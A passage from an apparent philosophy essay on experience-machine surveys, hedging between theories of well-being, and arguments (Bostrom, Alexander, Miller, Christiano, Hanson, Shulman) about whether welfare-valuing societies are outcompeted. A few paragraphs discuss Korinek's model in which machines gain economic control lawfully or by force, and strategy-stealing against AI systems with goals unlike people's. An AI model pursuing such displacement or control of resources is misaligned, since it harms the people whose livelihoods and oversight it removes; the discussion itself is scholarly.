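Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, explains why hedonism wouldn't be proved even if most people favoured the machine. In the paper's example, Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine, because she thinks the added pleasure would outweigh the loss of reality. De Brigard's results also fit this view, since many more students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative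 was prison than when it was Monaco.

Rowland therefore repeated the test, this time telling 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that Boris would be exactly as happy either way. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Hedonists should think the two lives equally good, but Rowland gave people no box for that answer. He replies that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the boxes. That reasonably answers the complaint about the missing box, but not what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses no pleasure by it and there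 is a 5% chance that it is good for him. Her choice would look like a rejection of hedonism even though she is almost sure that hedonism is true. A good test has to make people give up a noticeable amount of pleasure for reality, as Nozick's did.

The most informative newer test varied whether people would be leaving their real family and friends behind. In his 2018 conference slides, Weijers reports giving 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk a more carefully worded version of Nozick's thought experiment, in which the machine would let them meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but no real ones. Of these, 42% accepted. Among another 101, who were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, 68% accepted.

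Both groups were told to ignore the effects on other people, so this rise is hard to explain by duty alone. Much of what people want from reality seems to be the people they love. This supports hedonism less than the headline figure of 68% suggests. If a woman stays out of the machine because she wants her actual sister rather than a perfect imitation, she cares about something besides how her life feels. The result is more encouraging for people who design virtual worlds, because the sisters could stay together in a simulation that real people share. An unreal life could involve several different losses, and people may mind solitude most.

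Professional philosophers don't seem to be much better judges than other people. Guido Löhr (2018) gave both groups several versions of the experience machine thought experiment, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored the scenario or added to it. One philosopher, for example, answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

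### What the tests imply for redesigned minds

Pearce's proposal would give people a higher range of moods without putting them in a tank. A woman changed in this way would still have her real sister and would know what was going on in her life, so most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine don't apply to her. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested an option closer to her situation, an experience pill, and found that 53% of people accepted it, compared with 29% for an experience machine.

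The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that these are different choices and that nobody should compare them. The pill changes how a person feels without giving her a false picture of the world, but her feelings no longer suit the occasion. This is a fair objection in the argument over hedonism, but the difference is useful to anyone deciding whether to redesign minds, because it suggests that many people who object to living in an illusion don't object to feeling better. A pill is also more familiar than a brain in a tank, which may explain part of the increase. The 47% who still refused might not want Pearce's redesign.

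A study by Inglis (2021), the first of these experiments run at a Chinese university, used a scenario closer to utilitronium. Inglis described a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high without any virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that this was a good future that people should want to achieve. Inglis concludes that this refutes hedonism about well-being.

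That goes too far, because the question was about what kind of future to aim for, not what is good for each person in it. Participants may also have imagined boredom, although the machine would prevent it, or felt disgust at the comparison with heroin. But the question is close to the one a society would face in deciding whether to turn a planet into utilitronium, and almost no participants were in favour. A convinced utilitarian may be right that people are bad at imagining unlimited happiness, but she would still have to explain why her own judgement deserves more trust than theirs.

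### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

Many of the worries that make the experience machine a poor test of hedonism are good reasons to refuse a real one. A philosopher asking what well-being consists of can rightly set them aside by stipulating that the machine never breaks and that the people who run it are trustworthy. But a real company might go bankrupt or raise its prices, and a user who had forgotten that she was in a machine couldn't complain. If she had children, they would still need her.

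The freebie problem also gives a practical reason to hedge between theories of welfare. Suppose a society must choose permanently between two plans for its members. The first gives them nothing but pleasure, and a hedonist scores it at 100. The second gives them slightly less pleasure, together with real friendships and an accurate understanding of their lives, and the hedonist scores it at 90. An objective list theorist might score the plans at 20 and 90. Someone who is 80% confident in hedonism and 20% confident in the list theory should expect 84 from the pleasure plan (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) and 90 from the mixed one. The pleasure plan has the higher expected score only if she is more than 87.5% confident in hedonism.

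The mixed plan is the better choice because it is nearly the best by one theory and far better by the other. Pearce's gradients have a similar advantage, since hedonists would get most of what they want and people who value knowledge, friendship or satisfying their desires would lose little. Utilitronium would be extremely valuable if classical utilitarianism is true and consciousness works as utilitronium's supporters hope, but it could be worthless if either assumption is false.

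This sort of calculation can also let a theory that someone almost certainly rejects decide her choice, just because it assigns very large values. If utilitronium would score 100,000 on the utilitarian's scale, a person who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the utilitarian is right should expect at least 1,000 from it, and would have to prefer it to the mixed plan's 90. It is also unclear whether a utilitarian's 100 and a list theorist's 100 measure the same thing. One alternative is to give each theory a share of the available resources in proportion to how plausible it seems, so that some distant matter might become utilitronium while people went on living as people. This is less exact than multiplying probabilities by scores, but it prevents one theory from determining how all the resources are used.

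People have less need to hedge in advance when they can undo a choice, but they may not leave even when they can. The answers from De Brigard's students suggest that many people would stay in a machine simply because they were already in it, and someone whose tastes had changed along with her mood might see nothing to go back for. Her contentment could mean that the change was good for her, or only that it had altered the standard by which she judged it. A society could learn more by changing a few volunteers at a time, so that there would always be people with the old tastes to compare them with. Utilitronium would contain nobody who could report a mistake, and any irreversible choice of values raises the same problem.

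Miserable people are the best people to start with when optimising experience directly. Nozick asked his readers to imagine an ordinarily pleasant life, because almost anyone might prefer the experience machine to torture. Someone with severe depression or constant pain has much more to gain from a higher range of moods than a contented person does. She would probably also find it easier to work, learn and see her friends, so an objective list theorist would have as much reason as a hedonist to offer it to her.

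## The case that societies devoted to welfare would be outcompeted

A way of life that suited people, such as spending six years on Bach or having a permanently better mood, might disappear even if nobody could show that it was bad for them. Competitors who spent nothing on music or mood would have more to spend on everything else, and after enough time they might own nearly everything.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is the fullest early statement of this worry. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution and technology will go on producing richer minds and better lives because they have done so until now. First, he argues, the past is poor evidence. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to look back would be living on one of the rest and would see a long run of success. Second, a good trend can end,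 and he describes two ways this could happen while intelligence and wealth keep growing. He predicts neither, and argues that nobody has strong reason to think that they are the default course or that they aren't.

### Outsourced minds and joyless work

Both scenarios are easiest to picture with uploads, which are software emulations of particular human brains and can be copied and run at different speeds. In the first, the "mindless outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload who needs arithmetic only for her accounts can rent an arithmetic module when the accounts are due. Later she rents language, and eventually an executive module that reads her goals and runs her affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so the market favours them. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking may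 enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but their work costs more, and over time they lose out.

At the end of this process there might be no conscious beings left. Most people assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. A network of rented modules could similarly be clever and productive without feeling anything, and it would have no people in it. Bostrom doesn't object to minds made of silicon, but he thinks such a world would be worthless because nothing in it would be conscious. In his later book *Superintelligence* he called it a "Disneyland with no children", in a passage that *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes at length.

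Splitting minds into modules may not be more efficient than keeping them whole. Bostrom concedes that a maths module might have to fit a particular language module so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. Similarly, companies today keep many tasks in-house because finding and checking a contractor costs money. It is also unclear whether a network of modules would lack experience, because nobody has a tested theory of which systems are conscious.

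In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers are conscious but do nothing worth doing for its own sake. Bostrom lists humour, love, sport, parenting and philosophy among the things that give human life much of its meaning. People enjoy them because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that those dispositions will help in future. The fittest worker might spend every waking moment on repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

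How bad that would be depends on what the workers' lives would be like. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the chapter in which Bostrom returned to these scenarios, lists reasons why uploads might or might not be happy working all the time. Employers would probably copy people who like work, and uploads would be free of injuries, but happiness might not make anyone work harder. The guide also quotes Robin Hanson, an economist who has studied uploads in detail. He advises people to consider such a society from its residents' point of view before rejecting it, because foragers once despised the life of farmers, and farmers that of industrial workers. A hedonist could welcome a trillion contented workaholics, but an objective list theorist would object that, however cheerful they were, they had no friends or children. The outsourcers' world looks much worse, since almost every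 theory of well-being implies that a world without experience contains no welfare.

### Why present prosperity may be temporary

Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom attributes this to an "evolutionary disequilibrium", in which people's inherited desires no longer suit the conditions they live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce descendants until contraception separated sex from reproduction.

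If technology and society stayed exactly as they are, Bostrom would expect desires to adapt, so that later generations might want large families for their own sake or instinctively dislike birth control. Culture could change faster than genes. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to contraception, whose women had nine children on average, and research in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive success than women with under seven years of schooling. The argument also depends on the children of large families going on to have large families themselves, which these figures don't show because they only compare groups at a given time.

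Biology limits how fast the human population can grow, because a couple can have about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature. Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages would lead to more surviving children until competition for work pushed wages down again. For the last two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, so average income has risen instead. Bostrom thinks Malthus's mechanism would take hold again if people wanted more children or could have them faster.

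Uploads would remove the second obstacle. A copy is an adult from the moment it starts running, and Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days or less. Suppose that 1,000 uploads double in number every week in an economy that doubles every year, which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. After ten weeks there would be about a million uploads, but the economy would be only 14% larger. Any scheme that promised each upload a decent income would go bankrupt. A few people eager to copy themselves would be enough to start the process.

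Settling space would only delay the problem, because exponential growth would eventually overtake the growth in available resources. If ships set out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would grow with the cube of the time since they left. After *t* years, it would be growing at a rate of 3/*t* a year, which is 3% after a century and 1% after three centuries. From then on, even a population that grew by only 1% a year would have less and less space per head. This calculation treats matter as evenly spread, and real ships would be slower. Better technology could get more out of each kilogram for a while, but presumably not without limit.

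Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, raises a related worry without assuming uploads. His economic model treats both humans and machines as entities that supply labour and use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. Production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. While machines are unproductive, each extra one leaves less for people, but once they are productive enough to add more than they use, the economy can support more people than it could without them.

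Whether people benefit depends on who controls the output. In Korinek's model, machines could gain control lawfully, by being more productive or saving more patiently, or they could take it by force. He concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and that people are in danger because fixed resources are scarce. The model shows that this outcome is coherent but doesn't establish how likely it is. In the model, machines need neither malice nor consciousness to displace people, because they can buy up the land by investing patiently.

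A fall in *average* income also doesn't necessarily make everyone poor. If a billion new uploads live at subsistence while a million old families keep their property, the average is very low but the families are as rich as before. *Superintelligence 18* doubts Bostrom's suggestion that most biological humans would end up very poor and living on their savings. It says they should do quite well, provided they own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and don't multiply too fast.

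### A smaller share of a larger world

Bostrom's paper distinguishes losing absolutely, by dying out, from losing only relatively. Relative losers might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while their share of the population and its wealth steadily shrinks. Bostrom calls those at risk "eudaemonic agents", meaning agents that stay conscious and keep their interest in activities worth doing for their own sake, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient.

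An invented example shows how much these two outcomes can differ. Two societies start with equal wealth. The first invests nearly everything and grows by 10% a year. The second spends more on concerts, long holidays and good hospitals, and grows by 9%. With continuous compounding, the second society's share of their total wealth after *t* years is 1/(1 + e^(0.01*t*)).

| Years | Wealth of the investing society | Wealth of the spending society | Spending society's share |
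|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 69 | about 1,000 | about 500 | 33% |
| 230 | about 10 billion | about 1 billion | 9% |
| 460 | about 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁸ | 1% |

The spending society's share of total wealth falls from a half to a third in one lifetime and is close to negligible after 460 years. Yet by the time its share has fallen to a third, the society is about 500 times richer than when it started. If its population has stayed the same, wealth per person has grown just as much. The society has been outcompeted only in relative terms, and citizens who didn't know about their neighbours would have no reason to feel that anything was wrong.

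Bostrom nevertheless counts relative decline as a disaster. He compares competitors who care only about fitness to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. An uninhabited galaxy that might have held vast numbers of people living well would instead fill with machinery that benefits nobody.

This verdict also assumes that the well-being of people who would otherwise have existed counts. Someone who cares only about the people who actually live in the spending society will think things have gone very well. It assumes, too, that the competitors' lives are worth much less. The investing society might consist of thrifty people who love their children and go to fewer concerts, in which case the world loses little when they succeed. The outcome is most clearly a disaster when the winners are Bostrom's outsourcers.

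Bostrom accepts part of this point. Later in the same paper he allows that agents without eudaemonic interests could do more good than harm, even while reducing the eudaemonic share, if they made the total large enough. Robots that own property and feel nothing might have this effect. The total amount the eudaemonic agents end up with should therefore matter, and a shrinking share is bad only to the extent that they could have had more. In a race for unclaimed territory they could have had more, because the slower society can't have any planet the faster one reaches first.

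Both societies would have to slow down long before year 460. Nobody could multiply a planet's wealth by 10¹⁸, and as the arithmetic about starships showed, expansion into space can't sustain 9% growth for centuries either. If both societies reached the limits of growth after 69 years, the spending society would keep its third for as long as they stayed at peace.

### Competitors who would rather not compete

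In Bostrom's scenarios, people who want to win replace people who want to enjoy themselves. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) adds that competition can take away what people value even when all the competitors value it. He calls these situations multipolar traps, in which nobody wants the result but nobody can avoid it alone. He names them after Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, who in an Allen Ginsberg poem stands for whatever keeps a cruel civilisation going.

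In one of Alexander's examples, families bid for houses near good schools. A couple takes a second job to outbid the neighbours, so the neighbours take one too. Everybody ends up in much the same house as before, with less time at home. Each family acted sensibly, but all of them would have been better off if they had agreed to keep to one job. He thinks many traps have this structure. Competitors find something they can sacrifice to gain an advantage, and the first to sacrifice it does well. Once everyone has copied them, the advantage is gone, but anyone who stops making the sacrifice falls behind.

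The families who lose out get a worse house, but in the harshest cases the losers die. Alexander imagines clever rats who arrive on an island full of food and spend their days making art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its young starve. After some generations there are no artists left, even if no rat dislikes art, and any sect that revives art dies out.

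Alexander gives four reasons why human life hasn't gone the same way:

- Resources are plentiful for the moment. He compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, when the first animals to find it eat like kings.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who never let his slaves sleep would get less work from them, and no sect can have more than about one baby per woman per year.
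- Winning often requires pleasing people. A coffee plantation has to attract workers and sell to customers, so it can't treat either of them too badly.
- People can coordinate, through governments, guilds, religions or simply by shunning cheats.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up the spare resources, and they wouldn't need sleep. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer has to offer wages that anyone would accept. Coordination is the hardest to judge, because the internet helps people organise but also helps them evade laws. A well-run country that banned dangerous technologies would, in his view, still have to compete with countries that didn't.

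Alexander credits Hanson with calling the present the "dream time", a rare period in which people can afford art, philosophy and odd beliefs. A passage quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* predicts that our descendants will remember this era as the time when people were freest to believe "crazy non-adaptive things" and act on them. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, Alexander adds that uploads could edit themselves, so competitors would not have to wait for a helpful mutation. An upload who noticed that her love of chess was hurting her business could delete it that evening. He warns that the second half of the essay is "total crackpottery", but this point comes in the first half and is a reasonable extension of Bostrom's argument.

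*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that this pessimism assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. This answers the school-district case well, because people who care a little about their neighbours, and know that their neighbours care about them, find it much easier to agree on a rule and keep to it. It answers the rat case less well. If food is short enough, a sect that gives 5% of its food to outsiders loses more of its young than one that gives nothing, and selection gradually removes the generosity along with the art. Altruism helps when it leads to cooperation that benefits those involved, or when there is enough to spare.

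The essay's examples show that such traps exist, but they are weaker support for its forecast, because Alexander chose them to illustrate traps and there are also many cases in which people escaped. He extrapolates from the four restraints to claim that technology at its limit leads to something very bad. That claim would fail if coordination improved faster than the other three restraints declined.

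### Decline without a rival

A society could also shrink with nobody competing against it. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed this as an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that intelligent aliens should seemingly be common but nobody has detected any. He suggested that aliens get addicted to computer games rather than blowing themselves up.

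Miller starts from the same gap between desires and reproduction that Bostrom describes. Animals can't pursue reproductive success directly, so they pursue signs of it, such as sweet food and attractive mates. Technology can supply these signs without the reproductive success, and usually with less effort. Watching a sitcom like *Friends* is easier than maintaining friendships, and filming a space adventure is much easier than colonising a galaxy. Miller calls this "fitness-faking" technology and thinks it develops faster than people's resistance to it. He thinks every intelligent species therefore faces a "Great Temptation" to feel successful instead of being so, and that most species gradually give more time to pleasure and less to their children until they die out.

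Some lineages might resist. If people differ in self-control and pass the difference on, Miller expects the survivors to be hard-working, devoted to their children and horrified by virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. He thinks this is already happening among religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists.

In Miller's account, optimising experience leads directly to being outcompeted. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because their pleasures slow their growth, whereas Miller's pleasure-seekers lose because they stop wanting to do the things that sustained them. Unlike Bostrom's survivors, Miller's have families and value gardens and rivers more than output, so many people would think their lives were good, if rather strict. The temptation he describes would be greatest for people whose pleasures no longer depended on what they did. Pearce's gradients of bliss might largely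 avoid it, since a parent would still feel better when her children were well than when they were ill.

Miller offers very little evidence. He says people began reading more novels and having fewer children after the invention of the printing press, but wages, schooling, child mortality and contraception also changed over those centuries. His only systematic data are a list of the ten companies that usually received the most patents around 2005, among them IBM, Canon, Intel and Sony. He takes the list to show that most inventions now concern virtual entertainment. But it counts patents by company, and much of what those companies made was office machinery, or chips that were also used in hospital scanners and aircraft. He introduces his central claim, that every intelligent species goes through such a phase, with "I suspect".

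The conjecture also has trouble explaining the paradox it is meant to solve. If a resistant minority survives on most planets and values hard work and large families, it should expand, and we should have found its descendants. Miller could say that resisters are rare or prefer to stay at home, but then those extra assumptions, not his conjecture, would explain why we have found no aliens. He admits at the start that intelligent life may be less common than scientists suppose, which would explain it just as well.

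Miller's argument is also difficult to apply to life after advanced AI. His species dies out because adults grow old and have too few children to replace them. People with excellent medicine might live for a very long time, and uploads with backups even longer. They could play games for ten thousand years without raising children and still survive, as long as something else defended them.

### What the conclusion requires

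None of these writers proves that a society devoted to welfare must be outcompeted. That follows only if several assumptions are all true, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely they are.

For the argument to work, successors have to inherit the values that give a society its advantage. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who think God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population in three generations. The arithmetic is right, since two people out of every hundred become 128 while the other 98 stay at 98. But the supporters also reported that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement did no better, each couple would keep 1.6 of its eight children, too few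 to replace the two parents, and the movement would shrink.

Digital minds would inherit values far more reliably, because a copy starts with exactly the values of the original. This would help whoever is multiplying fastest, and also eudaemonic agents, who could check every copy for unwanted changes. Bostrom doubts that checking would be enough, since minds also change through learning, new abilities and contact with other minds. He adds that some people alive now would happily give up leisure to multiply, so such competitors wouldn't need to arise by accident.

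The second requirement is that the spending on welfare continues. A society that spends once and then grows as fast as its rival loses very little. If the spending society in the example had given up a tenth of its wealth at the start and then grown at 10% like its neighbour, it would have held 47% of the total permanently. Its share dwindled because it spent again every year. Carl Shulman replies that a society could postpone most of its spending until the competition is over. Welfare may also be less of a competitive disadvantage than it appears, or even an advantage, if rested people do better work or if wit and music display abilities that others want in a partner.

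The argument also requires continued competition between countries. Bostrom points out that a single country can't escape by reforming itself. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete human minds, and such minds would flourish there. But the country would then grow more slowly than countries without the policy, and selection would act on countries instead of individuals. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy before anyone overtook them. He therefore thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could stop the process if it turned out to be the default.

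The last requirement is that nothing effectively protects societies that fall behind. Secure property rights would let a slower society keep what it already owned, so it could decline relative to others without dying out, but they wouldn't stop a faster society from claiming unowned planets first. Bostrom doubts that these rights would hold against immensely powerful competitors, who might take what they wanted in a coup or lobby for laws in their favour.

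In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposes a system of property rights that treats an upload and all its copies as a single legal unit, with one vote and one guaranteed income. Anyone could make copies, but each lineage would have to support its own members, so a lineage of 30,000 would impoverish only itself. Others reply that thrifty lineages would still have to defend their shares against lineages that put everything into competing, which might attack through force, hacking or politics. They add that an authority strong enough to prevent such attacks would amount to a singleton.

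Bostrom is less certain that societies devoted to welfare would be outcompeted. Even if property rights broke down and a general war for resources followed, he thinks less efficient eudaemonic agents might survive, because alliances would probably include both eudaemonic and other agents. If advanced minds could prove to one another that they had committed themselves permanently, a coalition that needed more members might promise some eudaemonic agents lasting protection, and it couldn't break that promise after winning. He regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a settlement.

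## The case that good values can compete by spending later

The spending society in the earlier example fell behind because it paid for concerts and long holidays every year while its rival invested. It could instead have invested nearly everything, as its rival did, while the competition lasted, and gone to concerts afterwards. Both societies would then have grown equally fast, and the one that cared about concerts would have kept its half.

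The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea behind this plan its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with different goals from people's could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". This is influence people can use for whatever they turn out to want.

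The reasoning is that energy, money and allies are useful for almost any purpose, so wanting to spend them on happiness later doesn't make an agent worse at gaining them now. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both would build the same factories, sign the same treaties and fight the same wars. They would differ only at the end, when one turned its resources into happiness and the other into paperclips.

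The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then ignore it and win with that strategy herself. This argument works even if nobody knows what the strategy is. A society competing with a real rival has a harder task, because it has to find out what the rival is doing and then do the same.

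Jessica Taylor proved a more precise result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, players compete for shares of a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 20 of 100 players form a hostile coalition, and the other 80 know how it chooses its moves. The 80 can split into four teams of 20, each independently choosing its moves the way the coalition does. All five teams then use the same strategy, so each can expect a fifth of the total, and the 80 players can expect four-fifths between them.

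Small groups get no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which players share the prize only if they pick the same action as the majority. If 51 players secretly agree on one of 1,000 actions at random, each outsider has one chance in 1,000 of matching them, and the 51 can expect to keep nearly everything. Taylor also warns that what works depends on circumstances. A country on a plain can't copy a rival that got rich by mining its mountains, and would have to find an equivalent.

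Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, a critic, suggested that it is better understood as a goal for people to work towards. It could fail in several ways, and the hardest case may be a rival that doesn't want resources *for* anything.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how such rivals might arise in space. Colonists travel in "seeds", each of which lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up an economy there and launches more seeds. An empty oasis goes to whoever arrives first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

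Anyone at the front would then have ancestors who put everything into speed. On average, only one of the seeds leaving each oasis would survive to settle another. If two survived, colonists could accept more deaths to go faster, and those who did would pull ahead.

They would also put enormous resources into making their seeds tougher. Suppose a colony has to launch a trillion seeds for one to get through. If tougher seeds died half as often per light year, one in a million would survive the same journey, so the colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each of them.

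Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would use their resources to catch up rather than stay and build lasting civilisations. Unclaimed stars are a commons in the economist's sense, because anyone who holds back to save one may lose it to someone who doesn't. If the colonists all wanted something besides speed, this would be one of Alexander's multipolar traps, but Hanson expects selection to favour colonists who mainly want to stay at the front.

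### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much of an advantage such colonists would have. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and produce little welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts were sure to take almost everything, there would be little point in worrying about how to use distant galaxies well. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good as a universe full of Eudaimonians.

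Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start producing welfare. They would only need to give their probes an added instruction to stop racing eventually and do something worthwhile. The instruction could be a detailed description of the intended future or simply a command to obey orders that arrive later.

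A self-replicating probe would already have to carry fuel, engines, manufacturing equipment, an AI system to run them, and star maps and technical knowledge that might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might increase the data by only a billionth. The rest of the probe could easily outweigh its data storage by orders of magnitude, so it might lose only a trillionth of its speed. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts.

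The difference is a hundredth of a light year, so at close to the speed of light the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days late after ten billion years. Shulman expects random events to matter far more, such as meteorite impacts or the uneven spacing of stars. His figures are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were badly wrong. If the penalty were a million times as large, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

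If unclaimed stars went on forever in every direction, any penalty would eventually be decisive. Shulman imagines the two civilisations starting ten light years apart. After a trillion trillion light years of travel, a one-in-a-trillion penalty would put the Locusts a trillion light years ahead. They would have surrounded the Eudaimonians, who might keep a sphere billions of light years across but would lose virtually everything beyond it.

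The expansion of the universe ends the race long before that. Galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so a probe leaving now could never reach most of them. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years, on a scale that allows for the expansion. Over that distance, Shulman's penalty would delay the Eudaimonians by less than a week.

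Mutation could still turn Eudaimonians into Locusts. If a copying error deleted the welfare instructions from one probe, its descendants would never stop racing, and over many generations they might take over the front. Animals pass on significant errors in every generation, but a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and use error-correcting codes. If it keeps three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of having a particular digit wrong, and goes by the majority, it gets that digit wrong about three times in a trillion.

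The number of generations also affects how much competition can change what colonists want. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. Sandberg describes an alternative from his earlier work, in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes then repeat the process among the stars there. That plan involves few generations, so selection would have far fewer chances to act.

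### When burning stops paying

Locusts might also gain speed by using up resources that Eudaimonians would rather keep. In Shulman's extreme examples, a Locust colony might take apart whole solar systems to fuel rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching the front, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that would help it send the leaders advice on going very slightly faster.

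The Eudaimonians would copy these methods at first, wherever they gave a noticeable advantage, because burning one star is worthwhile if it wins more than one on average. But the gain shrinks as fewer unclaimed stars remain. Suppose that burning a star gives its owners a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning all the unclaimed stars ahead of them. With 10,000 stars ahead, they gain ten on average and should burn it, but with only 100 ahead, they gain a tenth of a star on average and should keep it. They would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

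Most of what the Eudaimonians claimed would be in the regions they reached late. If matter is spread evenly through a sphere, seven-eighths of it is in the outer half of the radius. They could therefore burn everything they held in the inner half of the radius and still have most of their territory left.

Sandberg calculates that sending fast probes needn't use up much of the universe. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can travel without being destroyed, and beyond that limit more fuel doesn't help. Supplying the fuel also takes little territory, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. To give each probe 100 million times as much energy as the solar system could supply, a civilisation would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide.

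Sandberg accepts that wasting resources could sometimes still give a group an advantage. Two groups at the speed limit might launch huge numbers of extra probes, each hoping that one of its own would arrive first. He also warns that colonists who lose contact with one another before agreeing on ground rules could waste a great deal. His calculations therefore suggest that physics doesn't make Hanson's wildfire inevitable, but they don't show that colonists would behave sensibly.

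Shulman's plan gives the Eudaimonians a share of the stars comparable to the Locusts', provided they can defend it using few resources once the Locusts run out of empty territory. The Locusts still keep the stars they reach first.

### Who has to be patient

Hanson accepted much of this in his reply to Shulman. He agreed that colonists who control a large part of the early front could end up with much of the unburnt resources. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and settle at an oasis only after it had fallen too far behind to make much difference to the competition at the front. But Hanson thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

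That answer works for the journey, because a well-designed probe's goals needn't change over ten billion years. But somebody still has to plan this far ahead, write the instructions correctly and pay for the launch. Shulman thinks people would have reasons to do so. Launching the first probes would take huge resources, and a machine that only multiplies isn't a very exciting cause. Probes that eventually build something could offer their backers scientific information and a buffer against attack. Within our galaxy, they could even send matter home over many millions of years.

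Hanson also referred Shulman to his own later work, which is less bleak than the wildfire. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that colonists can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources at oases far behind the front. He says competition works against this "only weakly". If a few settlers stayed behind at even a few rare oases, they could develop them and spread through the neighbourhood, filling the regions behind the front with life.

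In Hanson's account, the first settlers could hold an oasis indefinitely, because invading it wouldn't be worth the effort. A region's population would therefore depend on how common each type of colonist had been at the front and how often each had left settlers behind. This would help the Eudaimonians. If both types were equally common at the front but only the Eudaimonians left settlers behind, they could also move into oases that the Locusts had abandoned and use whatever remained unburnt. Hanson claims little certainty for this, estimating at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

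### Why people alive now need not wait

Under Shulman's plan, a society can still provide some welfare throughout the race if the resources this takes stay fixed while its wealth grows. It would not have to put off all enjoyment for ten billion years, which would be no use to anyone alive today.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Let W be a society's wealth, g its growth rate before welfare spending, and C the fixed amount it spends on welfare each year. Its wealth then changes at the rate

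W′ = gW − C

If it starts with wealth W₀, its wealth after *t* years is

W(*t*) = (W₀ − C/g)e^(g*t*) + C/g

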